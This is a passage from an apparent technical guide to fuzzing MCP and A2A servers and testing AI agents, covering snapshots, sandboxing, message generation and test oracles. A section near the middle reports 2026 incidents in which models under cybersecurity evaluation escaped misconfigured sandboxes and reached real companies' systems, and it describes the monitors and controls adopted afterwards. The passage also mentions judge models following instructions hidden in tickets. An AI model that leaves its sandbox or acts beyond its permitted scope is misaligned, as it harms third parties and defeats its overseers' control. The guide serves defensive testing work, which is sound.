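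The fuzzer can also take a temporary snapshot partway through a conversation. For example, to change only the last 20 packets of a 120-packet test, it sends the first 100 once, saves the machine's state, and tries many versions of the ending from there. The paper reports that reusing a temporary snapshot as few as 50 times gave a significant speedup.

These are average speeds over ten 24-hour runs, with the difference in branches that the faster fuzzer reached:

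| Server | AFLNet, tests per second | Starting snapshot only | With frequent temporary snapshots | Branches compared with AFLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bftpd | 4.2 | 670 | 1,250 | +2.2% |
| LightFTP | 6.1 | 1,557 | 2,041 | +9.8% |
| OpenSSH | 23.6 | 136 | 830 | −0.1% |
| ProFTPD | 2.6 | 333 | 518 | +70.4% |

Most of the speedup came from the starting snapshot, which avoids repeating the server's start-up. The fuzzer also replaces real network traffic with a faster imitation, so resets don't explain all of the speedup. Speed can be a misleading measure of a fuzzer, as the last column shows. On bftpd, running nearly 300 times as many tests per second reached only about 2% more branches.

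Frequent resets can also hide bugs. In dcmtk, a medical-imaging toolkit, AFLNet's tests gradually corrupted the server's memory until it crashed. With a reset after every test, the damage could not build up, and *Nyx-Net* found the crash reliably only with a memory checker or with frequent temporary snapshots. The support-desk server could have a similar bug, such as a memory leak that causes a crash after 5,000 searches. A test plan should therefore include some long runs without resets.

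Temporary snapshots could save money in agent tests. Suppose an agent makes ten model calls before it reads a ticket and three afterwards, and the tester wants to try 50 versions of the ticket. Starting over each time takes 650 model calls. Saving the machine's state just before the ticket arrives and restoring it for each run reduces this to 160. But all 50 runs then share the same opening, so they show little about what the agent would do after a different opening.

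The snapshot also excludes a model that runs on a provider's computers. This isn't a problem if the scaffold sends the whole conversation with every request. If the provider stores the conversation, its copy will contain messages that the restored scaffold has no record of. Neither SnapFuzz's nor Nyx-Net's published tests involved a language model, so their speedups don't carry over to agents.

### Keeping side effects away from real systems

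Containers offer limited protection because they share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A program inside a container can exploit a flaw in the kernel to gain access to the host. A micro-virtual machine is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, designed to start quickly. A program that takes over this kernel still has to break through the virtualisation layer to reach the host. A micro-virtual machine usually uses more memory and takes longer to start than a container.

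Some harnesses have their own protections. Agent-Hellboy's MCP fuzzer confines file operations, filters out dangerous patterns, and places harmless substitutes for certain system commands where the target will find them first. This can stop a fuzzed tool from opening many browser windows on the tester's computer. These protections are weaker than a virtual machine, because a program can bypass a substitute by calling the real command by its full path. In the local testing example, the tester also has to turn on the safety system with an option.

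Containers and virtual machines often have internet access by default, so the tester needs an outbound allow-list, which blocks every outgoing connection except those to named destinations. An agent that uses a remote model needs at least one exception, for the model's API. Each further exception may permit more than the tester intended. For example, a package registry may accept uploads as well as downloads.

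The tester should also assume that the agent can read every password and key inside the test environment. Where possible, these should be dummy credentials, which have the right format but don't give access to anything. If a test needs a working login, the login should belong to an account used only for testing. The key for the model's API can stay outside the environment, in a proxy that adds it to each outgoing request.

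### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that their models had reached real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. All three used Irregular, an outside company that tests the security of AI systems, and in all three cases the models had internet access that should have been blocked. Because the cases may share one cause, they are poor evidence of how often such errors happen across the industry.

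Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for the secret it had to find. In one scenario, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular normally checks for such matches and attributed missing this one to human oversight.

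Testers can avoid clashes with real companies' domains by using names ending in `.test`, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. They can also check the network block by having the harness try to contact an outside server they control before each run. The harness should try every route, including name lookups and any proxy, and refuse to start the test if any connection succeeds.

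Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were part of the three incidents. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the company found them only in July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic says that checking all internet paths beforehand, monitoring logs in real time and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the incidents, because a random 1% sample of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

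Google's incidents happened during tests in May. Irregular informed Google at the end of July, and Google confirmed the incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported on them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to disclose them publicly because its model had done no damage. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Google had made sure the three companies knew. She also said that Google had worked with its partner on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes", as quoted in Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. Her statement doesn't include details of those changes.

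Meta's spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*).

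Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the fullest published list of changes. It says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When outside organisations test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's interface, and keep the keys for that interface outside the test environment. It also asks them to verify this configuration before every evaluation, and to let the model look for weaknesses in the environment beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

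Under the guidance, the test prompt should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet. Such a claim was false in the July incidents. Evaluators should also confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent that can't complete it may look for a solution outside the permitted area.

During a test, a monitor should check that the agent's actions stay within the permitted scope and end the test if they don't. In Anthropic's evaluations, a classifier can block a suspicious tool call before it runs. Anthropic has also added to its pre-release tests a deliberately misconfigured task that has no solution within the permitted scope.

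In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. By the end of August, it blamed both, so better isolation addresses only part of the problem. OpenAI's incident also shows the limits of an allow-list. By Anthropic's account, that environment was sealed and the way out was a previously unknown vulnerability, so a correct network rule wouldn't have been enough without a stronger sandbox.

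Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and that removing it makes the results less realistic. This argument is persuasive for tests of hacking ability but much weaker for a support-desk agent, because the tester can usually supply local copies of the few services the agent needs.

### Simulated tools

A fake tool server can simulate a tool more fully if it keeps track of what the agent has changed. For the support desk, the tester could write this simulation in ordinary code, as a small program with twenty invented tickets in memory. If the agent deletes T-1042, later searches no longer return it, and the harness can check the final list for changes. Reloading the twenty tickets resets the simulation. AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that receive hostile tool replies, uses hand-built environments of this kind.

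Writing simulated tools takes time, and each contains only the behaviour its author anticipated. If the real `search_tickets` sometimes times out and the simulated one never does, the tests will not show how the agent handles a timeout.

A language model can imitate tools with much less preparation, as in the research system ToolEmu. The model receives a description of the tool, the agent's latest call, and the earlier calls and replies, then writes a plausible reply. A tester can cover a new tool by writing a description instead of a program, so this method suits a first search through many tools and scenarios.

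The model imitating the server can give wrong replies that change the test result. Suppose the agent deletes T-1042 and then searches for it. The model may still return the ticket, so the agent deletes it again, and the tester records a repeated deletion that the real server would not have caused. The model may also accept a limit of 500, which the real server would reject, or return a made-up ticket that matches whatever the agent searched for. Because its replies vary, the same failure may not appear on the next run. Implausible replies may also make the agent behave as if it were in a test.

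The tester can avoid some of these errors by keeping the list of tickets in ordinary code and using the model only to write free text, such as a customer's complaint. The harness can also check each reply against the tool's output schema. If a failure depends on what the simulated tool returned, the tester should rerun the test with the real tool in an isolated environment. Neither kind of simulation can find bugs in the real tool server, because the server's code never runs.

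To study behaviour that would be dangerous to test on real systems, Anthropic had another language model simulate every tool call. The scenarios were based partly on the 2026 incidents. Anthropic ran them on several of its public models and on a model that it had deliberately trained in flawed environments. The deliberately trained model behaved much worse. The results show what the models attempted, but not whether the same actions would have worked against real software.

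### When the server belongs to someone else

Test messages may damage somebody else's server even if the harness runs in a sandbox, so the tester needs the owner's permission before sending them. Their agreement should list the tools and accounts the tester may use, a maximum request rate, and a contact in case something breaks. It should also specify who will restore deleted data, since the tester can't take a snapshot of the owner's machine.

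Being able to connect to a server doesn't mean a tester has permission to test it. Padilla found that 91.8% of the live MCP servers he tested lacked OAuth, a common login standard. Across all the servers he confirmed, he counted 687 tool instances that could run system commands without access controls. A fuzzer that called every tool it found with random arguments could delete a stranger's files.

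Padilla's study shows how a tester can limit harm when confirming a vulnerability. He confirmed one case of SQL injection by comparing the sizes of the replies, and kept no data. In another case, he inferred that a server would fetch an internal address for an outsider because its reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. He then reported vulnerabilities privately, with a 90-day embargo before publication. This reporting procedure gives owners time to fix a fault, but it starts after the test and can't replace permission to run the test.

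Even the owner's permission may not cover everyone affected. Many MCP servers run on shared hosting platforms, and their tools may call other companies' services. The hosting company and those other companies haven't agreed to receive large numbers of malformed requests.

Many MCP servers are available as ordinary software packages, so the tester can often install a private copy inside the sandbox and reset it at will. The copy may differ from the live server in version or settings, so testing it can miss faults in the live server, such as a login check that the owner has switched off.

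If testers target their own agent while it has a live connection to another company's tool server, every mistaken tool call it makes reaches that company. Connecting it to a fake tool server instead keeps those calls within the test.

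## Generating messages from schemas and protocol rules

Once the support-desk server is isolated and easy to reset, the tester has to decide what to send it. A server checks each message in stages, so a message that fails an early check never reaches the later ones. A good generator therefore breaks only one rule per message and records which one.

### Four layers of wrongness

A tool call can be wrong at four layers, listed here in the order in which a server normally checks them:

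| Layer | Example test | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | A `tools/call` message cut off halfway | Error -32700 |
| Valid JSON that breaks JSON-RPC | A call with no `method` field | Error -32600 |
| Valid request that breaks the tool's schema | `search_tickets` with a `limit` of 101 | Result with `isError` set to true |
| Schema-valid call that is unsafe or unauthorised | `delete_ticket` on another customer's ticket | Refusal, and the ticket still exists |

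Tests of JSON and JSON-RPC handling don't depend on a server's tools, so the same set works on any MCP server. Corvus, the program that Padilla wrote for his survey of public servers, sends messages with a wrong version string, no `id`, or an unknown method name. These messages have different correct outcomes. A message without an `id` is a notification, which gets no reply, so a harness that waits for an error will report a false failure. A request for an unknown method is well formed and has its own error code, -32601.

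Tests that break the tool's schema come from `inputSchema`. Many mistakes occur at the edges of a range, because a programmer can easily write "less than 100" instead of "at most 100". For `limit`, a generator should try at least these values:

| `limit` | Valid? | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 101 | No | Whether the server enforces the range |
| 1 and 100 | Yes | Whether the range is too narrow |
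| 10.0 | Yes | Whether the server follows JSON Schema, which counts 10.0 as a whole number |
| 10.5 | No | Whether the server silently rounds |
| "10" | No | Whether the server silently converts text |
| Missing | No | Whether the server enforces required fields |

A server that rejects 100 is as defective as one that accepts 101, so the valid values matter too.

When the schema has no rule for an input, a generator can't determine how the server should respond. The `query` field has no maximum length, so a query of ten million characters is valid, and the tester has to decide whether the server should accept it. The schema also doesn't forbid extra fields, so a call with an undeclared `include_deleted` field is valid. If the server passes all the call's arguments to a database function, that field may have an unintended effect.

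A schema can require `ticket_id` to be a string, but it can't express who owns the ticket. To test ownership, the harness needs two accounts, here called Ana and Ben. It first puts ticket T-2002 into the database with Ben as the owner. It then logs in as Ana and makes this call:

```json
{"name": "delete_ticket",
 "arguments": {"ticket_id": "T-2002"}}
```

The test passes only if T-2002 is still in the database afterwards. The harness should then delete the ticket as Ben, to confirm that the server refused Ana because she doesn't own it and not because deletion is broken for everyone.

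Valid values can also be unsafe. A search for "O'Brien" is an ordinary query, but its apostrophe can break a database command that the server builds by joining pieces of text. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to formatted text. Markdownify accepted any non-empty string as a `url`, so a caller could make it fetch pages from the server's internal network. A patch then blocked private addresses, but a user pointed out that callers could still bypass the check.

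### Why random byte changes rarely get through

Consider the arguments of a normal search, written without spaces:

```json
{"query":"refund","limit":10}
```

If a fuzzer replaces one of these 29 bytes, chosen at random, with one of the 256 possible byte values, about 21% of the results are still valid JSON. Eleven of the bytes are punctuation, where almost any change breaks the format, and more than half of all byte values are illegal inside a string.

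Only about 8% of the results also satisfy the tool's schema, and more than nine in ten of those just search for a misspelled word. The chance of producing a `limit` of 0 is about 1 in 1,500, and no single replacement can produce 101. Fuzzers often make several changes at once, and after five random replacements, only about 1 result in 2,500 is valid JSON.

Coverage feedback helps, but the fuzzer still spends much of its time arriving at valid JSON by trial and error. A structure-aware generator avoids this by parsing a valid message into fields, changing one, and writing the result as valid JSON. Random byte changes are still a good way to test the JSON parser itself.

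Agent-Hellboy's MCP fuzzer generates structured values using its own strategies and Hypothesis, a Python library that produces test data from a description of the allowed values. It can vary both tool arguments and protocol messages.

The generator should label each message with the rule it breaks, so that testers can tell correct rejections from faults. In Agent-Hellboy's *MCP Server Fuzz Results & Fuzzer Testing Guide*, 49 of 50 runs on a chart-drawing server ended in an exception, and the guide lists these exceptions under "Vulnerabilities Detected". They include rejections of wrong types, missing fields and invalid option names, which the guide also describes as good validation. A few may be real faults, such as rendering errors and calls that took more than 60 seconds, but the total counts them together with correct rejections.

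The same result suggests that the generator rarely reached the drawing code. For a tool with complicated arguments, the tester can start with one call that works and change a single field at a time.

### Sequences from recorded traffic

Some faults appear only when several messages arrive in a certain order. *AFLNET* (Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2020) describes a fuzzer that starts with recorded exchanges between a real client and the server, so the tester doesn't have to describe the protocol. Each seed is a whole sequence of messages, and the fuzzer can change bytes within a message or rearrange complete messages.

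AFLNet also estimates the server's state from the codes in its replies. For example, in a file-transfer exchange that *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (2024) reproduces, the server replies with code 331 when it needs a password and 230 when the user has logged in. AFLNet treats each code as a state. According to *APFuzz* (2026), AFLNet favours states that it has rarely exercised and those that have previously led to new coverage. It then mutates a recorded exchange that reaches the chosen state.

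Response codes are only a rough guide to state, and some protocols don't have them. *StateAFL* (2021) notes that AFLNet needs a separate parser for each protocol, and that AFLNet's developers had to construct codes from other fields for some targets. StateAFL doesn't depend on response codes, and it ran on every server in its evaluation without protocol-specific changes.

AFLNet's approach suits A2A better than MCP because A2A replies contain task states such as `TASK_STATE_WORKING`, while replies to successful MCP calls all look much alike. A tester could build a label from the tool's name, the `resultType` and the `isError` value, but a successful search would get the same label before and after somebody deleted T-1042.

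*AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes AFLNet as the first protocol fuzzer guided by both code and state coverage. Much of the evidence about AFLNet comes from papers that use it as a baseline for a newer tool. The comparisons in the previous two sections show that it's slow, but not how much its use of response codes contributes to its coverage.

### Sequences from data dependencies

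RESTler, Microsoft's fuzzer for web services, builds request sequences without recordings. It reads an OpenAPI file, which describes a service's requests and replies, and works out which requests return data that others need. *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) calls this relationship a producer-consumer dependency. RESTler adds one request at a time. According to *REST-ler* (2018), it keeps a new sequence only if earlier replies supply every object that the last request needs. It fills other fields from short lists of values, such as 0, 1 and -10 for a whole number.

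In the support desk, `search_tickets` is the producer and `delete_ticket` is the consumer. The harness can also use identifiers from search replies to try sequences that a normal client would avoid, such as deleting T-1042 twice, or searching as Ben and deleting as Ana.

RESTler can plan these links in advance because OpenAPI files describe replies as well as requests. MCP tools seldom describe their replies. Shi and colleagues collected descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found that only 234 had an `outputSchema`. An MCP harness therefore has to find identifiers in the replies it receives, for example by searching the text for "T-" followed by four digits.

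The number of possible call sequences grows quickly with their length. One of the servers in Agent-Hellboy's tests has 26 tools. If every tool could follow every other, there would be 456,976 sequences of four calls, which would take about two and a half hours to run at 5 ms per call. Sequences of five calls would take more than three days, even with only one set of arguments for each tool.

*Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021) describes three ways RESTler builds request sequences. Its exhaustive mode adds every compatible request to every existing sequence. A faster mode limits the number of sequences by adding each request to at most one, so it may miss some request orders. A third mode extends sequences at random. RESTler gets no coverage information from the server, whereas *WuppieFuzz* (2025) combines stateful sequences with coverage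 feedback.

RESTler logs a possible bug when the server returns an HTTP status code in the 500s. That rule would miss many MCP failures, because a server can report a tool's failure inside an ordinary JSON-RPC result. A tester can reuse RESTler's method of building request sequences but needs a different rule for detecting failures.

### Language models as a source of protocol rules

When a protocol has no machine-readable schema, a language model may have learned its rules in training or be able to extract them from the documentation. ChatAFL extends AFLNet with such a model. It prompts the model for templates of the protocol's messages, so that the fuzzer can change values without breaking the format, and adds messages to the recorded seeds. *Towards Reliable LLM-Driven Fuzz Testing* (2025) notes that ChatAFL queries the model again when coverage stops growing.

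*MultiFuzz* (Maklad, Wael and colleagues, 2025) credits ChatAFL with significant gains in state and code coverage over AFLNet and NSFuzz, but criticises it for unreliable output, invented details, and assuming that the model already knows the protocol. This assessment isn't neutral, because the paper presents a system designed to improve on ChatAFL. For an MCP server, ChatAFL's template step would add little because `tools/list` already supplies the schemas, but the model could still suggest realistic values and useful orders of calls.

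*LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes Chatfume, a tool that has a language model write a program to generate message sequences. Chatfume first asks the model to choose a few important states from the protocol's documentation. The model then writes Python code that moves between these states at random, with a probability for each step. A second program, which the tester supplies or has a model write, turns each step into a message. After 20,000 to 50,000 sequences, Chatfume sends the model a summary of the failures and asks whether to add or remove a state.

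In a one-hour comparison, Chatfume used 5,980 language-model tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge), while ChatAFL used 216,596. The comparison doesn't show which tool found more faults for the money, because the two store different sets of test cases.

Chatfume found 12 potential bugs: eight in PyModbus, three in Moquette and one in HMQ. Only the HMQ bug crashed the program. Chatfume found no new bugs in its other two targets. Huang and colleagues had reported all 12 bugs to the developers but were still waiting for confirmation.

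Huang and colleagues also compared Chatfume with FUME, an older fuzzer for MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices. Chatfume reached the first crash about 9% sooner on average, but over only three runs. They write that Chatfume generated more unique test cases in all three of their throughput runs, yet their table shows that FUME generated more in the third, 925,739 to Chatfume's 899,816. They didn't measure code coverage.

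Huang and colleagues' sample program also shows how a model can get protocol rules wrong. The program follows a connection request with CONNACK 70% of the time. In MQTT, CONNACK is the server's acknowledgement, so a client should never send it. A fuzzer may send it deliberately, but doing so in most sequences leaves less time for normal conversations.

A language model can also infer a state model from the server's source code. In *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine* (2024), AFLNet covered 22% to 32% more statements with state models inferred this way than with those from four other methods, averaged over five 24-hour runs. This approach requires the source code, and the state model can reproduce the program's mistakes. If the support-desk server never checks ownership, a state model inferred from its code may treat deletion by Ana as normal.

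### A state model of the A2A specification

Lotfi and colleagues' system, A2ABreak, used language models to turn the text of the A2A version 1.0.0 specification into 929 formal statements and checked each against the original. Only 283 of the statements describe states or transitions between states, and the rest mostly describe data fields. The first graph had 38 states and 245 transitions. After the system merged duplicates, the model had 37 states and 76 transitions. People reviewed the work between stages, and one complete run cost about $41 in model fees.

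A tester could generate message sequences from such a model. For each transition, the harness would take the shortest path to that transition's starting state and send the message that triggers it. The harness could also send messages that the model doesn't allow in that state, such as a request to cancel task-77 after it has completed.

A2A has no reference diagram to check the model against. On 14 other protocols that have one, A2ABreak recovered 70% of the known transitions on average, but only 32% of the transitions it produced were in the diagrams. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the low figure to the diagrams leaving out behaviour that the specifications define. A tester should still check a surprising failure against the specification before treating it as a server bug.

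A2ABreak then searched the A2A model for security weaknesses. Five runs produced 17 candidates, and an automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the remaining 16. They removed one duplicate and judged 11 of the other 15 to be real weaknesses, a precision of 73.3%.

The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall (the share of real weaknesses that the search found). With 73.3% precision, that score implies 100% recall. That recall figure can cover only weaknesses among the candidates, because nobody knows how many others the specification contains. The reviewers were also judging their own system. Lotfi and colleagues reported the two most severe findings to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee has responded and is working with them on the specification.

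### What conformance tests can miss

A conformance test checks whether software follows a specification. MCP's official conformance suite can act as a client to test a server, or as a server to test a client. A2A's official suite, the Technology Compatibility Kit, sends requests to a running agent. It separates mandatory requirements from those that apply only if the agent declares a capability in its Agent Card. Messages from these suites can serve as seeds for a fuzzer. The suite and the server need to use the same protocol version.

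A conformance suite shouldn't fail a server for behavior that the specification allows. Lotfi and colleagues argue that fuzzing can test conformance but can't reveal gaps that every compliant implementation inherits from the specification.

One of their findings is a good test of this claim. In A2A, a `contextId` groups related tasks into one conversation. The protocol ties each task to the client that created it, but doesn't do the same for the conversation. Suppose the billing agent has discussed a refund in conversation ctx-9. Another logged-in client that knows this identifier can start a new task in ctx-9, and the support-desk agent may answer using the billing agent's messages. The support-desk agent would still comply with the specification, so it would pass a conformance test.

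The claim is correct if the fuzzer's oracle is the specification. But the tester can use a different oracle, such as the rule that one client must never learn what another client told the agent. The harness would put a random codeword into ctx-9 from the first account, send a request to ctx-9 from the second, and search the reply for the codeword. If it appears, the agent has leaked data, even if the specification allows it. The harness should repeat the test, because a model may have the codeword in its input without including it in a given reply.

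If a single agent leaks, the agent may be badly written rather than the specification being at fault, because an agent could check who owns the conversation and still comply with the specification. If several independent implementations leak in the same way, the specification becomes a more likely cause, but someone has to read it to find out.

The tester also has to think of testing conversations from two accounts, and an analysis like A2ABreak helps with that. Lotfi and colleagues analysed only the specification, so fuzzing could complement their work by testing running agents. They suggest simulating an A2A network and fuzzing its message flows as future work.

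### What direct messages have found

Padilla's July 2026 survey used Corvus to audit 414 live servers. Of the tool's 34 modules, 13 only examine metadata and schemas, and the other 21 send messages. Corvus could therefore observe how deployed servers behave, whereas VIPER-MCP analysed source code. Corvus flagged 52 servers for how they handled malformed JSON-RPC messages, 31 for weak schema checks and 38 for command injection, in which text from an argument runs as an operating-system command.

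Padilla hasn't measured how often these flags are correct. The figure of 52 is also hard to interpret because he describes it in two ways. In his method, it counts servers that reveal internal details in their errors, but in his results, it counts servers that accept malformed messages without an error. Revealing internal details is a leak, while accepting a slightly malformed message may be harmless.

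The 68 reported vulnerabilities are stronger evidence because Padilla reviewed them by hand, but some of the proof is indirect. For example, a connection attempt that timed out could also explain the 11.9-second reply, so the delay doesn't prove that the server could read anything at the internal address.

Padilla alone wrote the tool, interpreted its signals and confirmed the results, and he acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias. The audit left out 226 of the 640 confirmed servers because they rejected the probes, replied in a non-standard form or had gone offline, so well-protected servers may be underrepresented.

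Shi and colleagues studied vulnerabilities that other people had already reported. They found 53 in 45 MCP servers, 35 from a US government database and 18 from issues on GitHub:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 9 |
| Unauthorised access | 6 |
| DNS rebinding, in which a website reaches a local server | 4 |
| Requests to addresses the server should not contact | 3 |
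| Code injection | 2 |
| SQL injection | 2 |

In 43 of the 53 cases, an argument reached a sensitive operation without adequate checks. Such an argument is usually a valid string, so a generator that only produces messages that violate the schema would probably miss most of these vulnerabilities. Testers looking for security faults should spend much of their effort on calls that follow the schema.

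Public reports don't show how common each fault is, because they reflect what security researchers look for. A server crash caused by truncated JSON, for example, may never appear in a vulnerability database.

Shi and colleagues examined 41 repaired vulnerabilities and found that four were still exploitable. A tester should therefore keep every message that exposed a fault and resend it with several variations after the repair, because a patch may block only the exact value in the original report.

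## Deciding whether a test has failed

After each run, the harness classifies the recorded behaviour as a pass or a failure, using a check called an oracle. A crash is easy to detect, but an agent can delete the wrong ticket while sending only valid messages, receiving no errors and continuing to run. Detecting that failure requires a different oracle, and oracles become less reliable as they depend more on judgement.

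The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that an oracle can miss a defect or reject valid behaviour, so testers have to check the oracle as well as the agent.

### Crashes, hangs and invalid messages

The strongest evidence of a fault is a server process that exits without being told to. False alarms are rare, although a server may exit because the test machine ran out of memory, or deliberately, as some stdio servers do when a message arrives before the handshake. But checking only for crashes misses most faults, because server code usually catches its own exceptions. If a query containing an emoji breaks `search_tickets`, the server may return "Internal server error" and keep running. *LogicHunter* (2026), a paper on testing agent frameworks (the libraries that developers use to build scaffolds), describes crashes as an unreliable signal in such software.

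A hang is less certain evidence of failure, because the server may only be slow. The harness can resend the message to a fresh copy of the server with a time limit ten times as long.

The harness can also check every message from the target against the protocol and the tool's own schema. This catches a reply whose `id` matches no request, or output that doesn't fit the declared `outputSchema`. It misses valid messages with the wrong content, such as a reply to Ana's search that contains Ben's ticket. False alarms usually come from applying the wrong rules, such as those of an older protocol version, or from treating a recommendation as a requirement.

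### Hooks on dangerous functions

Some failures don't show in the replies. A command injection can run an attacker's command and still return ordinary search results. To detect this, the tester can put a hook on a sink, a function where attacker-controlled data does damage. The hook is a small wrapper that records the arguments of each call before allowing or blocking it. The research system VIPER-MCP uses such hooks.

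Suppose the harness sends a `query` containing an apostrophe and a random word, and a hook records every command sent to the database. The server has an injection flaw if the word becomes part of the command's structure, but not if the server passes the word separately as text to search for. A hook that only checked whether the word was present would raise a false alarm on every correctly handled search.

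Hooks miss any function the tester didn't wrap, for example when a tool passes text to another program that runs it. They also can't detect a missing permission check, because the database command that deletes Ben's ticket at Ana's request is well formed.

### Checking the final state

The harness can instead compare the database before and after a run. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete ticket T-1042 from a database of twenty tickets. The run passes if T-1042 is gone and the other nineteen tickets are unchanged. Without the check on the other nineteen, an agent that deleted everything would pass. AgentDojo, the benchmark with hostile tool replies, also uses state checks.

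A state check misses effects outside the data it compares, such as a sent email, and damage that the agent later undoes. If the agent deletes T-1050 by mistake and then recreates it, the final database looks right. A rule on the trace, such as "no `delete_ticket` call for any ticket except T-1042", would catch the mistake. State checks also wrongly fail runs that make harmless changes, such as a new timestamp, or that reach a valid solution the tester didn't anticipate.

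The checking code can also have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose oracle worked out the correct final state by running a reference solution in the agent's own environment, but never undid that solution's changes. A harness that scored a run after the session ended therefore read the state left by the reference solution, not the agent. In the support desk, the reference solution would delete T-1042, so an agent that had done nothing could pass.

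The paper's remedy is to test the oracle like any other program. Its test suite combines five rules about state with three cases whose correct verdict is known. The paper injects 21 variants of seven kinds of defect into the oracle to see whether the suite detects them, and also runs the suite on the unmodified oracle to check for false alarms. For the support desk, a tester could begin with three scripted agents: one does nothing, one deletes only T-1042, and one deletes every ticket. The oracle should pass only the second.

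### Comparing implementations and related runs

If nobody has written down the correct result, the tester can use differential testing, which means sending the same messages to two implementations and looking for differences. This would reveal, for example, that two A2A agents interpret a missing version header differently, but someone would then have to check the specification to find out which is right. Differential testing misses mistakes that both implementations share, and it flags permitted differences, such as the order of tickets or the wording of an error. *LogicHunter* describes both differential testing and crashes as unreliable signals for agent frameworks.

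Metamorphic testing needs only one implementation. It checks whether an expected relation holds between the results of related inputs. If a search for "refund" with a limit of 10 returns seven tickets, the same search with a limit of 20 should return the same seven. The tester doesn't need to know which tickets are correct, but a server that always leaves out the newest ticket would pass this test.

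Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, groups such relations for agents into four families:

- **Permutation:** Reordering the list of tools shouldn't change the result.
- **Perturbation:** A little noise in the request shouldn't change the verdict.
- **Composition:** If one agent in a pipeline produces a correct result, the next agent should produce one too.
- **Oracle:** The output should have known properties, such as a required format.

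False alarms occur when the assumed relation doesn't hold for the task or when results vary randomly between runs. Suppose an agent completes a task in 90% of runs, whatever the order of its tools. If the tester runs it once with each of two orders, the results will disagree 18% of the time. The tester should therefore compare success rates over many runs.

### A language model as judge

Some requirements are hard to turn into code, such as "the agent must not mislead the customer about a refund". For these, a tester can give a language model the trace and the requirement and ask whether the agent met it. This is the most flexible oracle but also the weakest, because the language model can make the same kinds of mistake as the agent.

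A judge that reads only the agent's final message may believe a false claim that the ticket still exists. A judge that reads the trace may follow instructions hidden in a ticket. *LogicHunter* warns that a model relying on outdated training knowledge can raise false alarms by flagging valid new features of an agent framework as errors. The paper also describes such judges as too expensive for more than tens of test cases, which rules them out for checking every message in a fuzzing run.

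Some evidence suggests that models are better at writing test inputs than at predicting correct results. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write unit tests from descriptions of short programs, then sorted the incorrect tests by cause. In all seven benchmarks, a wrong expected result caused about 80% or more of the errors, and a bad input caused the rest. These percentages don't carry over to current judges, because GPT-4.1-nano is a small model, now well behind the best, and judging a trace is a different task from writing a unit test.

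One way to improve a judge model is to show it past decisions. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes AgentAuditor, a tool that finds earlier labelled interactions that resemble the new one and uses them to guide the model's verdict.

Testers should measure a judge's error rates on runs that people have labelled. Small error rates matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the agent fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of good runs. It flags 18 real failures and 49 good runs, so only about 27% of its alarms are correct. A tester can use such a judge to choose which runs a person should read, but not to count failures.

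### The dispute over MCP's launch commands

People may agree on what happened but disagree on whether it was a failure. An application that uses a local MCP server must supply a command to start the server, and MCP's official kits run whatever command the application supplies. OX Security, a software security company, found that GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, let users enter this command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that any command a user entered would run on the host computer, even if no MCP server started and the user received an error.

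OX Security published its findings on 15 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*. It called the behaviour a critical design flaw in the official kits. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* lists ten affected products, three of which had patches, and claims that the researchers ran commands on six live platforms. The figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is an estimate.

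Anthropic answered that the behaviour was expected. In a statement quoted by ITPro, it said this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX Security, Anthropic also said that developers were responsible for sanitising the input. OX wanted the kits to restrict which commands they run, for example with an allow-list, so that one change would protect every project built on them.

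A simple test harness can reproduce the behaviour by supplying a command that creates an empty file, then checking whether the file exists. OX and Anthropic would both expect the file to exist. The test passes if the rule is that the kit must run the command it receives, but fails if the rule is that text from a user must never become a command.

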